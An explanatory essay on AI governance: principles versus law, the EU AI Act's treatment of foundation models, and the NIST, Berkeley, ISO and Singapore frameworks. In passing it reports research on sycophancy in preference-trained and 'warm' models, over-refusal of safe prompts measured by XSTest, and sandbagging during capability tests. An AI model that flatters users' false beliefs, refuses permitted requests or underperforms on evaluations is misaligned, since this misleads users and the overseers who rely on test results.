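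A defender of principles might object that medical institutions do not guarantee good conduct either, and that medicine took centuries to develop them. Mittelstadt could accept both points, because he proposed more institutions, such as licences for developers of high-risk systems. *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics* (Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues, 2019) also compares AI ethics with medical ethics and concludes, more mildly, that agreeing on principles is important but only a starting point.

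A more cynical criticism is that companies may use principles to persuade lawmakers that their industry can govern itself. Jobin and colleagues reported this suspicion about companies' involvement in AI ethics. Papademas and colleagues describe a "chasm" between frameworks and practical methods, and suggest that some organisations may be engaged in ethics-washing, making a show of ethical commitment without acting on it. Their evidence is mostly about the lack of methods, though, and lacking a method does not necessarily make an organisation insincere.

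The strongest reply to Mittelstadt is that principles can become law. The history of the EU's requirement for human oversight shows how this can happen:

1. In 2019 the expert group put human agency and oversight first among its seven requirements.
2. In 2020 its self-assessment list asked organisations whether they had trained the people responsible for oversight, taken steps against over-reliance and provided a stop button.
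3. In 2024 the EU adopted the AI Act. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to the danger of relying on it too much, disregard its output, and interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure.

The similarity is probably not a coincidence. The Act's preamble recalls the 2019 guidelines and lists the seven requirements, although it describes them as non-binding. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) also notes that the Act takes the guidelines into account. The Act turns questions that companies could skip in 2020 into legal duties, with fines for violations.

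The change has been slow, however. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply to uses such as hiring and education from 2 December 2027, more than eight years after the expert group published its guidelines, and to safety components in many regulated products from 2 August 2028.

Lawmakers were also selective. The guidelines' seven requirements cover the environment, but for most AI systems the Act leaves environmental measures to voluntary codes of conduct. Once the law requires something, the law rather than the principle gives companies a reason to comply. The EU's experience therefore supports the modest defence that principles can give lawmakers a draft to work from, but it also supports Mittelstadt's view that principles need something more to make people follow them.

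### What happens when principles conflict?

Even a developer who wants to follow every principle may be unable to, because improving a system in one respect can make it worse in another. The OECD describes its principles as complementary and wants organisations to consider them as a whole, and the EU's expert group gave its seven requirements equal importance. Neither approach helps much when principles conflict.

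NIST is more open about such conflicts. It says that analysis can show how large a trade-off is but not how to resolve it, because that depends on the values at stake. It asks organisations to resolve trade-offs transparently and in a way they can justify.

UNESCO comes closest to ranking the principles. It also asks people to assess conflicts in context, but it requires any limit on human rights to have a lawful basis and be reasonable, necessary and proportionate. This rule would stop a city from giving up its citizens' privacy just to save a little money, but it would be less useful where both sides of a conflict involve rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination.

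There are good reasons not to give the principles a fixed ranking. Most people would accept a less interpretable model if it found more tumours, but might not accept one for deciding who goes to prison. A bank or hospital can weigh the principles for a particular use. The developer of a foundation model has to make some of these choices before it knows the use, and they affect every product built on the model. The companies that build those products can adjust the model's behaviour, but they may not be able to undo all of the developer's choices.

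### Preference training

Developers often train language models on people's preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the better of two answers. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the language model to produce answers that this second model scores highly. People tend to prefer helpful, polite answers, so one could reasonably expect RLHF to make a model more trustworthy.

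*More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) tested this expectation on four open models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters. The study trained them on a public set of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, and measured five aspects of trustworthiness before and after. On average, the models did 31% better on a machine ethics test of whether they could recognise immoral actions, and toxicity hardly changed. But stereotypical bias increased by 150%, truthfulness fell by 25%, and leaks of private information rose by 12%.

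One plausible explanation for the increase in bias is that the test measured how often a model agreed with stereotyped statements, and people may reward agreeable answers. The training data did not teach the models to agree only when the user was right.

These models were small even in 2024, so the percentages are no guide to the models of 2026. The percentages also measure different things, so it is hard to combine them or to judge whether a 31% improvement in recognising immoral actions is worth a 12% increase in privacy leaks. NIST's remark that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics" suggests that an average could mislead.

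A later experiment found a similar problem with friendliness. In *Training Language Models to Be Warm and Empathetic Makes Them Less Reliable and More Sycophantic* (2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five language models to give warmer answers. They used example answers instead of preferences, so the study does not directly repeat the earlier one. The warmer models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher than those of the originals. They were also more likely to agree with users' false beliefs, especially when the users said they were sad. Models trained to sound cold did not lose accuracy in the same way, which suggests that the warmth itself, and not merely the additional training, caused the errors.

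This is a practical problem for a discharge chatbot because frightened patients might both prefer a warm answer and be the most likely to receive a wrong one. A developer that tested only for user satisfaction would see the warmer chatbot as an improvement.

### Refusing dangerous requests

Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests. *XSTest* (Röttger et al., 2023) measures this with 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to "kill" (stop) a Python process. It also includes 200 unsafe prompts for comparison, because a model could avoid all unnecessary refusals by answering everything.

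Meta's Llama 2 completely refused 38% of the safe prompts with its standard safety instructions and 14% without them. Many of the refusals seemed to depend on individual words more than on whether the request was dangerous.

Whether a refusal counts as trustworthy depends on which principle one applies. A chatbot that refuses to say how many painkillers would be an overdose can protect a suicidal patient, but it also fails a parent who wants to know whether a child has taken too many. Under NIST's list, the refusal might improve safety but reduce reliability. Refusals could also be unfair if the model refused innocent questions more often when they mentioned a particular religion or ethnic group.

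Some of this conflict comes from poor design and can be reduced. In August 2025 OpenAI described safe completions, a training method that focuses on whether the answer is safe instead of whether the request looks dangerous. The model can then give a partial answer or general advice where it might once have refused. OpenAI reported that this made its models safer and more helpful on questions with both legitimate and harmful uses. For the question about painkillers, a model could leave out the exact dose, describe the symptoms of an overdose and tell the user to call a poison centre immediately.

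Even so, someone has to decide whether the model should give the dose. A pharmacist may need it, but a model usually cannot verify that the user is a pharmacist. A company that builds a product for hospital pharmacists could check its users' identities and allow more detailed answers. The developer of the underlying model has to choose a default for everyone else.

### Checking for bias without losing privacy

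To find out whether a system treats ethnic groups differently, someone usually needs to know who belongs to which group. Imagine that a hospital reviews 1,000 conversations with its chatbot and finds mistakes in 40 of them, an error rate of 4%. If 800 of the patients belong to the majority group and 200 to a minority, the same total could come from very different rates:

- majority: 16 mistakes in 800 conversations, or 2%
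- minority: 24 mistakes in 200 conversations, or 12%

The minority patients receive six times as many wrong answers per conversation, but the hospital cannot see this without data on ethnicity. Collecting that data is risky because someone might steal it or use it to discriminate. If the minority group is small, the hospital would need sensitive data about a larger share of its members, because a review that included only ten of them could not distinguish a real difference from chance.

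EU data protection law prohibits the use of data about ethnicity, religion, health and certain other matters unless an exception applies. The original AI Act made an exception only for providers of high-risk systems, who could use such data to detect and correct bias if they showed that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough. They also had to restrict access to the data and delete it afterwards.

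The 2026 amendment extends this permission. According to Mayer Brown, providers and deployers of AI systems can now use sensitive data where "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias, with appropriate safeguards, whether or not the system is high-risk. A hospital could therefore use such data to check a chatbot that only explains discharge instructions for bias.

The amendment settles part of a conflict that the 2019 guidelines left each organisation to resolve. It allows organisations to use sensitive data, which is generally restricted, but only as far as necessary to detect discrimination. It does not specify how large a difference between groups is acceptable at the hospital, or guarantee that patients will be willing to provide the information.

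It also helps the hospital more than the model's developer. The hospital may already have its patients' ethnicity on file, whereas the developer of a general chatbot usually knows little about its users. Asking users for their ethnicity, or guessing it from their messages, would create new sensitive records. The developer could instead write test conversations for invented patients and vary only their names or dialects. These tests protect privacy and can reveal whether the model responds differently to those signals, but they cannot show whether real patients misunderstood the advice or came to harm.

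## How do requirements for foundation models differ from those for conventional AI?

Most requirements for conventional AI start from a stated purpose and derive nearly everything else from it. This suits a bank that checks its credit-scoring model for bias, because the bank knows who applies for its loans and how a wrong score affects them. The developer of a general chatbot doesn't know who will use it or how its errors will affect them.

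### What a stated purpose settles

According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system's intended purpose matters both for deciding whether the system is high-risk and for judging whether it meets the requirements. For a model that scores applications for consumer loans, the purpose settles four matters:

- Users: loan officers use the model, and its scores affect people who apply for loans.
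- Test data: the bank can use past applications of the same kind, with records of who repaid.
- Acceptable error: the bank can weigh the cost of a bad loan against the harm to a reliable applicant whom it turns down.
- Responsibility: the provider answers for how the model performs within the stated purpose. A bank that used it to screen job applicants would be going beyond that purpose.

Testers need to define the limits of the data they test an AI system on. Car makers call the conditions in which a vehicle should work its "operational design domain". *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (Mock, Schmidt et al., 2024), a white paper from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, applies the idea to AI in general. A photograph taken in complete darkness, for instance, lies outside the domain of a system that recognises people. Once testers have defined the domain,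 they can divide it into parts, such as age bands and loan sizes, and search each part for weaknesses.

The purpose also determines how well the system has to perform. Mock and colleagues imagine the same person-recognition software being used to switch on a porch light for people but not for cats, and to help a regional train run without a driver. If the software misses someone at the porch, that person is left in the dark for a moment, but someone it misses on the railway could die.

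### Where the reasoning breaks down

A company that releases a general language model, both as a chatbot and for others to build on, can't fill in the same list. Its users might be children, surgeons or the customers of a firm it has never heard of.

The test data are a harder problem because, according to Mock and colleagues, it is practically impossible to describe the full range of inputs to a foundation model. They cite an experiment in which a language model read about a coin being flipped and had to work out which side was up. The researchers limited the domain to at most two flips, but nobody could set a similar limit for a model meant to answer any question.

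Without a domain, there is no single error rate to limit. A model's overall accuracy is an average weighted by how people use it:

A = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …

Each *a* is the accuracy on one task, and each *w* is that task's share of all use. Suppose a model gets 98% of translations right but only 70% of tax questions. If 90% of requests are translations and 10% are tax questions, its overall accuracy is 95.2%. If the requests are split evenly, the same model's overall accuracy is 84%. The developer may not know the shares in advance, and they will differ between products.

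Responsibility for a foundation model is divided along the chain from developer to deployer, and use is harder to distinguish from misuse. The AI Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as falling outside the intended purpose. This works for a credit-scoring model, but it is harder to apply to a language model, whose intended purpose includes writing letters. A request for a polite letter in the style of a bank could come from a bank clerk or a fraudster.

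Mock and colleagues conclude that nobody can prove a foundation model trustworthy in general. Such a proof would consist of many separate test results that together are sufficient, and no collection of results is sufficient for an unlimited number of tasks. They argue this from principle, not from experiments. Tests can still show that a model fails at something or does well at a particular task.

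### Eight points of comparison

| | Credit-scoring model | General language model |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Estimate whether an applicant will repay | Whatever users and builders ask of it |
| Training data | Past loans, chosen for the task | Text collected in bulk, before most uses are known |
| Accuracy | Share of repayment predictions that prove right | A different measure for each task |
| Fairness | Error rates in different groups of applicants | Also stereotypes and unequal quality of answers |
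| Explanation | The factors that lowered a score | A written reason, which may be false |
| Human oversight | A loan officer can overrule each score | Depends on the product |
| Change after release | The provider retrains one model for one task | One update can alter many products |
| Responsibility | Usually one provider and one deployer | Divided along a chain of companies |

Fairness has a broader meaning for foundation models than for conventional AI. A lender can check whether its model wrongly rejects more women than men. That test would not have caught the bias Mock and colleagues describe in DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, because the bias was in the images it produced, not in decisions about applicants. When people asked for a "CEO" or a "heroic firefighter", DALL-E mostly drew men until OpenAI took countermeasures. Even if a foundation model is fair, a company that fine-tunes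 it on biased data can introduce new bias.

Explanations seem easier to get from a language model because anyone can ask it for its reasons, but those reasons are more output from the same model. Mock and colleagues warn that they may be "invented justifications". For example, a rejected applicant could receive a fluent paragraph about their income when something else in the file had decided the outcome.

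Human oversight is also harder to specify for foundation models. A loan officer who sees a score of 540 knows what decision it is meant to inform, and can look at the file and disagree. The developer of a language model can't have a person review every conversation, so the builder of each product has to decide who checks what. Mock and colleagues add that language models' confident, human-like writing can encourage blind trust. They also worry that people who hand over tasks such as translation may lose the skill, and with it the ability to notice mistakes.

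### What carries over and what is new

Requirements for foundation models have become a research subject of their own, and *Trustworthy requirements for foundation models* (Song, Ojo and Curry, 2026) provides a survey and a roadmap. Many of the topics predate foundation models. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reviews bias, security, privacy, uncertainty, explainability and distribution shift (differences between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on), all of which could appear in a survey of credit-scoring models. The review also covers hallucination (false but plausible answers) and the detection of AI-generated content, which would have little place in such a survey.

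Some requirements for conventional AI apply almost unchanged to foundation models. Developers of either can keep technical records, manage risks, protect personal data and defend their computers against intruders.

Other requirements have the same name but need a new meaning for foundation models. Training data for a high-risk system should be representative of the people and places where the system will operate, but it is unclear what the training text for a general language model should represent. When the European Parliament drafted rules for foundation models in June 2023, it asked developers to assess whether their data were suitable and to avoid bias, without reference to a particular use. It also asked for adequate "performance" instead of the "accuracy" required of high-risk systems, and added predictability and the ability to correct the model. These requirements fit a general model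 better, but they are harder to test because they don't specify the task.

Five requirements have little or no precedent in rules for a credit-scoring model:

- Testing for dangerous capabilities. A credit-scoring model can't explain how to break into a computer network, however badly someone designs it. A general model may have abilities that its developer did not plan, so the developer has to look for them.
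- Securing model weights. Whoever copies a model's weights (its parameters) has a working model without its owner's filters or monitoring. A stolen credit-scoring model would mostly harm the bank.
- Documentation for downstream builders. A bank that trains its own model knows what went into it. A bank that builds on someone else's needs to be told about its abilities and limits.
- A copyright policy. A lender trains on its own records, whereas language models learn from books, articles and websites that belong to other people.
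- Marking generated content. Nobody mistakes a credit score for a photograph of a real event, but people do mistake generated images for photographs.

Most of these now have a counterpart in EU law. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists documentation, copyright policies, machine-readable marks and measures against risks such as loss of human control among the duties that can be enforced from that date. The marking duty has exceptions, and Mayer Brown gives the example of strictly technical industrial content that stays inside the company and that only a few professionals will see.

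### Checking the model and checking the application

Mock and colleagues divide assessment into checks on the model and checks on the application. Model checks verify basic properties without assuming a specific use, and give application builders the information they need for their own checks. Application checks establish whether a finished product is trustworthy for its purpose.

A bank that wanted a language model to summarise loan applications would follow their procedure roughly like this:

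1. It defines the task and the permitted inputs, for example applications for consumer loans in German and English.
2. It analyses the risks and sets measurable targets, such as a maximum share of summaries with an invented income.
3. It compares foundation models, using what their developers disclose and public benchmarks.
4. It collects data for adapting and testing the application.
5. It builds the application and tests it against the targets.
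6. It monitors the application in use.

The bank needs its own test data even if it does no training, because a model that ranks highly in step 3 may still misread this bank's forms. In step 2, the bank also settles any conflicts between principles.

But application checks can't replace model checks. The bank usually can't see the training data, so it can't find out whether the data included its test cases. Mock and colleagues also observe that companies can now build products on foundation models so quickly that they won't always do careful quality assurance. The people who know the application best may therefore have little time to examine it.

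### When the model changes underneath a product

A deployer's test results describe a product as it was on the day of the test. Suppose a bank buys an assistant that reads payslips and copies the applicant's income into a loan file:

1. The bank tests the assistant on 1,000 payslips and finds 10 errors. Its limit is 20, so it approves the assistant.
2. The developer of the underlying model replaces it with a newer version that does better on most tasks.
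3. The new version handles one common payslip layout differently and copies income before tax instead of after.
4. The assistant now makes 50 errors per 1,000 payslips. The bank's records still show 10.

Nobody at the bank has changed anything, and the company that sold the assistant may not have either. The danger is greater because, as Mock and colleagues explain, foundation models are very sensitive to the wording of a prompt, and developers find working prompts largely by trial and error, so a prompt that suited the old model may fail with the new one. The bank can protect itself by buying access to a fixed version, requiring notice of updates in its contract, and repeating its tests after each update. With a fixed version, however, the bank would also miss security fixes.

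Repeating only the accuracy test may not be enough. Ferrario imagines a hospital emergency department that uses AI to sort patients into high and low priority. After an outbreak of respiratory disease, the provider retrains the model on new hospital data in a series of overnight updates and adds new fairness rules and explanations. The hospital's own engineers also make changes. Accuracy remains stable, but clinicians discover that the explanations for different patients have become nearly identical, which makes them useless in conversations with families.

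The AI Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification", and in Ferrario's story the provider and the clinicians disagree about whether such a modification has taken place. Ferrario recommends that providers state the intended purpose precisely enough to test and report on trustworthiness in a standard form. This would help the bank with the payslip reader. But a general language model has no precise purpose, so its developer can't tell which changes will be substantial for which customers.

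### One flaw in many products

Shared models also change the arithmetic of error. Imagine that each of three banks wrongly rejects 5% of reliable applicants. If the banks use separate models whose mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all three reject the same reliable person is:

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125

That is one person in 8,000. If all three use the same model and it makes the same mistakes at each bank, the figure is one in 20. Real lenders fall somewhere in between, because even separate models learn from similar records, and banks that share a model may adapt it differently. Each bank could truthfully report a 5% error rate whether or not the banks share a model, so a requirement applied to one product at a time would miss the difference.

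A conventional model can also spread this way if a vendor sells it to many banks, but a foundation model can carry a flaw into unrelated industries, where people may not recognise that the symptoms have one cause. Some flaws also stay hidden until a particular application exposes them, so the developer's tests can miss them.

### When models act as agents

A credit-scoring model only produces a number, whereas an agent might collect an applicant's payslips, request a credit report, rank the application and email a refusal. According to Mock and colleagues, the agent's model outputs a request to use a tool, and the surrounding software detects the request, carries it out and adds the result to the model's input. The model then selects the next step.

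As a result, the agent works out its procedure while it runs. If it can choose among five tools at each step, there are 5⁴ = 625 possible sequences of four steps, and nearly ten million of ten steps. Many of these would make no sense, but testers can't try all the ones that would, and the result of each step depends on outside systems that may change. An agent's mistakes can also be harder to undo, because a loan officer can ignore a bad summary but can't recall an email that an applicant has already read.

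Requirements have to cover the whole system, including the tools an agent may use and the actions that need approval. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, providers should assess several components as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose, even if each would be exempt on its own. For example, a bank could not avoid the rules by having one agent sort applicants and another write to them.

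Disclosure requirements also differ. According to Mayer Brown, separate guidelines that the Commission adopted in July 2026 require an agent to disclose that it is an AI and on whose behalf it is acting. If its provider is unsure whether it will interact with people, the agent must disclose this by default wherever such contact is reasonably likely.

### How the AI Act gained a chapter on models

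The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by the risk of their intended use and had no rules for foundation models. Provisions on general-purpose AI began to appear late that year, according to Open Future's *AI Act and Open Source*. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, credits France with raising the issue months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

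The Council of the EU and the European Parliament had to agree on the law, but they took different approaches. The Council, which represents national governments, adopted its position on 6 December 2022. It wanted rules for general-purpose AI *systems* that might become part of high-risk ones, and left the Commission to adjust the details later. Parliament's position of June 2023 covered foundation *models* before they were built into a system, and put the requirements in the law itself.

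The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a negotiating note dated 28 November, describes a compromise that merged the two. General-purpose models got a separate title, with limited duties for all of them and further duties for those with systemic risk. The note justified the further duties partly because developers might not know or understand a model's outputs when they released it. Its thresholds for systemic risk were 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute and 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The final Act presumes systemic risk at a tenth of that compute.

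Negotiators reached a provisional agreement on the EU AI Act on 9 December 2023. They kept the risk-based approach to systems and added a definition of general-purpose models (European Parliament, *Artificial intelligence act*). The Act therefore regulates systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025). Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (*General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, 2024) see a shift from reactive to proactive governance, but question whether authorities can enforce the rules and whether the rules will last.

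### Systems sold for everything

The new chapter left a gap for systems that fall between a model and a specialised product, such as general chatbots. A general chatbot is an AI system, so the rules on intended purpose apply to it, but people can use it for tasks as different as writing a birthday poem and assessing a borrower. The Commission addressed this in the draft guidelines it published on 19 May 2026.

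Under the draft, a provider that presents its system as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions" must consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses. Otherwise the system's intended purpose includes those uses and it counts as high-risk, particularly if it is capable of them and people can be expected to try them. Forbidding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's advertising promotes it.

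Three hypothetical assistants, all with the same language model inside, would come out differently:

- An assistant whose provider advertises help with any business task, without limits, is high-risk.
- An assistant whose terms forbid credit decisions is also high-risk if its website shows a manager using it to rank loan applicants.
- An assistant whose instructions, contracts and advertising all restrict it to drafting letters is not high-risk on this ground.

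If a bank used the letter-writing assistant to score borrowers, it would change the assistant's intended purpose and could take on the provider's duties. This rule applies to systems that were not already high-risk. A vendor that advertises broadly is therefore more likely to keep these duties than one that sets clear limits, since the duties can pass to a customer who ignores those limits.

In the draft, a system's risk classification also depends heavily on its task, even within a single industry. A system that scores people for mortgages is high-risk, and a loan officer's involvement does not by itself change this. Systems that only explain the terms on an application form, only analyse companies' balance sheets, or mainly detect forged documents are not high-risk, but a general language model could attempt all four tasks.

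Lawyers disagree about how much is new. Hogan Lovells calls the draft guidelines a "very significant expansion" that could bring chatbots and agents under the high-risk rules. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) describes them as largely confirming that whoever directs a high-risk use bears the burden, but also as creating a presumption against broadly marketed systems. This presumption could affect many companies, since providers often advertise their assistants for recruitment and public-sector decisions.

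This approach is weak because a provider could rewrite all its documents consistently without changing the system, and a user could still paste in a loan application and ask for a score. The provider would have a lighter burden, but the applicant would be no safer unless the bank took on its new duties. A technical limit, such as making the system refuse to score individuals, would protect the applicant better than careful advertising.

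The guidelines are not binding. Consultation on the draft closed on 23 July 2026, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year.

### Should the law regulate models or uses?

Some of these difficulties would disappear if the law regulated only uses of AI. Lending rules, for example, could hold a bank to the same standards of accuracy and fairness whether it used a simple formula or a large language model, because a wrong refusal harms the applicant equally. Regulators who know lending could enforce the rules, and developers would not have to predict what other people might build with their models.

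Mock and colleagues offer good arguments for this position, although they do not oppose rules for models. They argue that how much fairness or reliability should matter in an application depends on its purpose, not on the technology it uses. If only applications can be proved trustworthy, requiring such proof for a model seems wasteful. Rules for models also need a way to decide which models they cover, and training compute is a poor measure of the harm a model will do when a bank uses it.

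A bank responsible for its use of a language model may have to answer for faults it can't see or repair, because only the developer has the training data and can retrain the model. Mock and colleagues doubt that developers with so much market power will provide evidence that their models are sound unless regulators or customers press them to. A large bank might negotiate for that evidence, but a small software company probably could not. Work is also duplicated when many companies using the same model search separately for a flaw that the developer could find once.

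Much of the dispute concerns who can find and fix a given problem. Only the bank can decide whether its limit for wrong refusals is reasonable, or make sure its loan officers have time to read the files. Rules on how a model is used suit these matters well. The developer is better placed to remove private information from the training data and to tell builders about known weaknesses.

Rules on how AI is used are least effective when there is no responsible deployer to follow them. Someone who steals a model's weights or asks a chatbot for malicious code will not comply with a requirement to assess risks. Computer crime laws can punish that person afterwards, but only the company that holds the model can secure its weights or test beforehand whether it would help with such requests.

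## How do voluntary risk frameworks apply to foundation models?

The company that trains a foundation model and a hospital that uses a product built on it can follow the same voluntary risk management framework. The best-known example is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. NIST and a group at the University of California, Berkeley, have since adapted it to foundation models.

### NIST's four functions

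NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* treats risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be. A chatbot that very occasionally doubles a dose may therefore need more attention than one that often misspells the name of a drug. NIST divides the work of managing such risks into four functions, which NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) describes roughly as follows:

- Govern: the organisation sets its policies, decides who answers for what, trains its staff and plans for faults in other companies' software and data.
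- Map: it describes what the system is for, who will use it, whom it could affect and what might go wrong.
- Measure: it tests the system for the characteristics of trustworthy AI, before release and regularly afterwards, and records any risks that it cannot measure.
- Manage: it ranks the risks, decides how to respond to each one, and prepares to handle incidents or switch the system off.

The functions contain 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Govern applies to everything the organisation does with AI, while the other three can apply to a single system. NIST expects most organisations to move from govern to map, because they can't choose sensible tests until they know who will use a system and for what. After mapping, they should know enough to make an initial decision about whether to go ahead with the system. NIST stresses that the actions are not a checklist, and organisations may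 select the subcategories that suit their needs and resources.

NIST wrote its AI Risk Management Framework for any kind of AI in any sector, but the map function is easiest to apply to a system with one stated purpose. One subcategory covers the system's "targeted application scope", which the developer of a general language model can specify only loosely. NIST also warns that a developer and a deployer may measure risk in different ways, and that the developer may not disclose its method. NIST says they share responsibility, but this doesn't settle which of them should do what.

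NIST released version 1.0 of its framework on 26 January 2023, and that version is still current. According to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page, NIST is revising the framework, and in April 2026 it published a concept note for a version for operators of critical infrastructure. The revision follows a July 2025 plan in which the White House told NIST to remove certain topics from the framework.

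### The Generative AI Profile

A profile adapts the framework to a particular technology, sector or activity. The one that matters most for foundation models is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), subtitled *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*. It covers twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse:

- weapons information: easier access to knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
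- confabulation: NIST's term for hallucination
- dangerous, violent or hateful content, including encouragement to self-harm
- data privacy: leaks of personal information, or correct guesses about it
- environmental impacts, mainly from the computing that models need
- harmful bias and homogenisation: unequal performance between groups or languages, and outputs that are too alike
- human-AI configuration: people who rely on a system too much, avoid it without good reason or become emotionally attached to it
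- information integrity: accidental misinformation and deliberate disinformation
- information security: help for hackers, and new ways to attack the AI system itself
- intellectual property: copying of protected works and exposure of trade secrets
- obscene, degrading or abusive content, such as sexual images of children
- value chain and component integration: models, data or software from suppliers that nobody has checked properly

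In 2024, NIST included only risks for which it had evidence and left out more speculative ones. It found that language models gave people planning a biological attack minimal help beyond what a search engine offered. That finding covered the models of 2024, so a developer can't rely on it for a model released in 2026.

The risks are followed by 212 suggested actions: 58 for govern, 39 for map, 72 for measure and 43 for manage. The actions cover 49 of the framework's 72 subcategories. Each has a code and a label showing which of the twelve risks it addresses. For example, MS-2.5-003 is the third action under subcategory 2.5 of the measure function. The action is to check the sources and citations in a system's output before release and during use, and it is labelled "Confabulation".

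The number of actions on a topic is a poor guide to its importance. A public working group advised NIST on four topics: governance, testing before release, incident disclosure and content provenance (the origin and history of a piece of text, image or sound). Dozens of actions therefore mention provenance. Only one specifically calls for showing that tests have construct validity, although it is among the hardest to carry out and affects how much anyone can trust the results of the others.

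NIST also leaves the hardest decisions to the organisation using its guidance. One action is to set minimum performance thresholds and consult them before approving a release, but NIST doesn't suggest what they should be. Another is to plan how to halt a system that poses "unacceptable negative risk". NIST gives examples of such risk, including severe harm that is already happening, but the organisation has to decide whether its own system has reached that point. It also decides which of the 212 actions apply to it.

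### What the Berkeley profile adds

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman et al., 2025) adapts NIST's framework for companies that develop the largest and most advanced models. It also covers research models and models that a company uses only internally, since anyone with access to such a model could misuse it.

NIST lets users choose freely among its actions, whereas Barrett and colleagues set out nine priorities as a minimum. They expect a developer to:

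1. review all the priority steps before each major decision to continue developing or to release a model
2. take on the risk-management tasks for which it has the necessary information or ability, or much more of either than others in the chain
3. set thresholds for unacceptable risk
4. identify foreseeable uses, misuses and effects on people
5. consider whether the model could cause severe or catastrophic harm, for example by failing in the same way in many products
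6. use red teams to search for dangerous abilities and weaknesses
7. keep track of important risks, even those that nobody can yet measure
8. reduce risks throughout the model's life, for instance through independent audits and gradual release
9. report risks to the people who need to know, including downstream builders and regulators

The second step partly settles how developers and deployers divide the responsibility that NIST said they share. Under this rule, the developer would search the training data for private information, and the hospital would check whether patients understand the chatbot's answers.

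Barrett and colleagues give more guidance than NIST on the third step. A threshold can be a number, a description or both. It should reflect what users, affected communities and society regard as unacceptable, and what the company is willing to risk. The policy should rule out any model with a substantial probability of causing severe harm that the developer has not adequately guarded against. For the most advanced models, the developer should also consider leaving a "margin of safety" between the worst plausible failure and the threshold, as engineers do in other fields.

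Suppose a developer decides that a model is too dangerous to release if it can break into more than 20 of 100 test networks. In testing, the model breaks into 12, but the testers think a more skilled team might get it into 18. Both figures are below the limit of 20. With a five-network safety margin, though, the worst plausible result would have to be 15 or lower, so the model would fail.

The developer still chooses all the numbers in this calculation, and Barrett and colleagues do not say how large a probability is "substantial". The estimate of 18 may also be too low if the model was sandbagging, which means performing below its real ability during a test. In that case, even a generous margin might not be enough. The 2025 version of the profile covers sandbagging in more detail.

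Barrett and colleagues are especially cautious about models that anyone can download, because the developer can't shut down copies already on other people's computers. They recommend a staged release first, which gives the developer time to find serious problems before releasing the weights. They recognise that openness has benefits, including more outside scrutiny, but suggest that developers can provide many of these without releasing the weights of their most capable models.

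The profile acknowledges that best practice in this field is still new and that its guidance rests partly on its authors' judgement. It doesn't cover everything that a particular industry needs, so it would be less useful to a hospital than to a developer.

### Certifying the organisation

A company can say that it follows NIST's framework, but NIST doesn't issue certificates. Companies can, however, be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, a December 2023 standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to run its AI work. ISO's well-known standards for quality and information security work in the same way.

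An auditor from a certification body usually begins by reading documents, including the organisation's AI policy, its criteria for judging risk, and a list of which of the standard's 38 reference controls it uses and why it left out the others. The auditor then interviews staff and samples records to check whether people follow the procedures. The records include risk assessments, assessments of the effects on people, staff training, incidents and internal audits. After granting a certificate, the certification body normally makes yearly visits and repeats the full audit after three years.

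For example, a developer's policy might require its safety team to approve every release. If the auditor asks for the approvals of the last three models and finds only two, the developer has to explain the missing approval and correct its procedure. But the auditor does not have to test the models' medical answers. If the developer allows 5% of those answers to be wrong, and its records show that it measured 4% and approved the release properly, the audit may find no problem. The certificate shows that the organisation has a system for making such decisions and uses it. Raza and colleagues observe that standards and frameworks of this kind typically don't prescribe a common set of measurements for AI systems.

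A good procedure has an advantage over a test result because it also applies to the next version of a model. A hospital could reasonably treat a certificate as evidence that its supplier is well organised. It should also check the certificate's scope, which may cover only one part of the company, and ask for test results for the product it is buying.

Two related standards offer guidance on adapting general risk management to AI (ISO/IEC 23894) and on assessing an AI system's possible effects on individuals and society (ISO/IEC 42005).

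### Singapore's frameworks and standards for agents

Singapore has separate voluntary frameworks for generative AI and for agents. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority and the AI Verify Foundation, which develops tools for testing AI, published the framework for generative AI in May 2024. It has nine parts:

- accountability
- data
- trusted development and deployment
- incident reporting
- testing and assurance
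- security
- content provenance
- research on safety and alignment
- AI for the public good

The accountability part addresses the same gap as the Berkeley profile by assigning each company in the chain responsibility based on how much control it has. The framework also encourages developers to disclose basic safety information in a standard form, similar to a food label.

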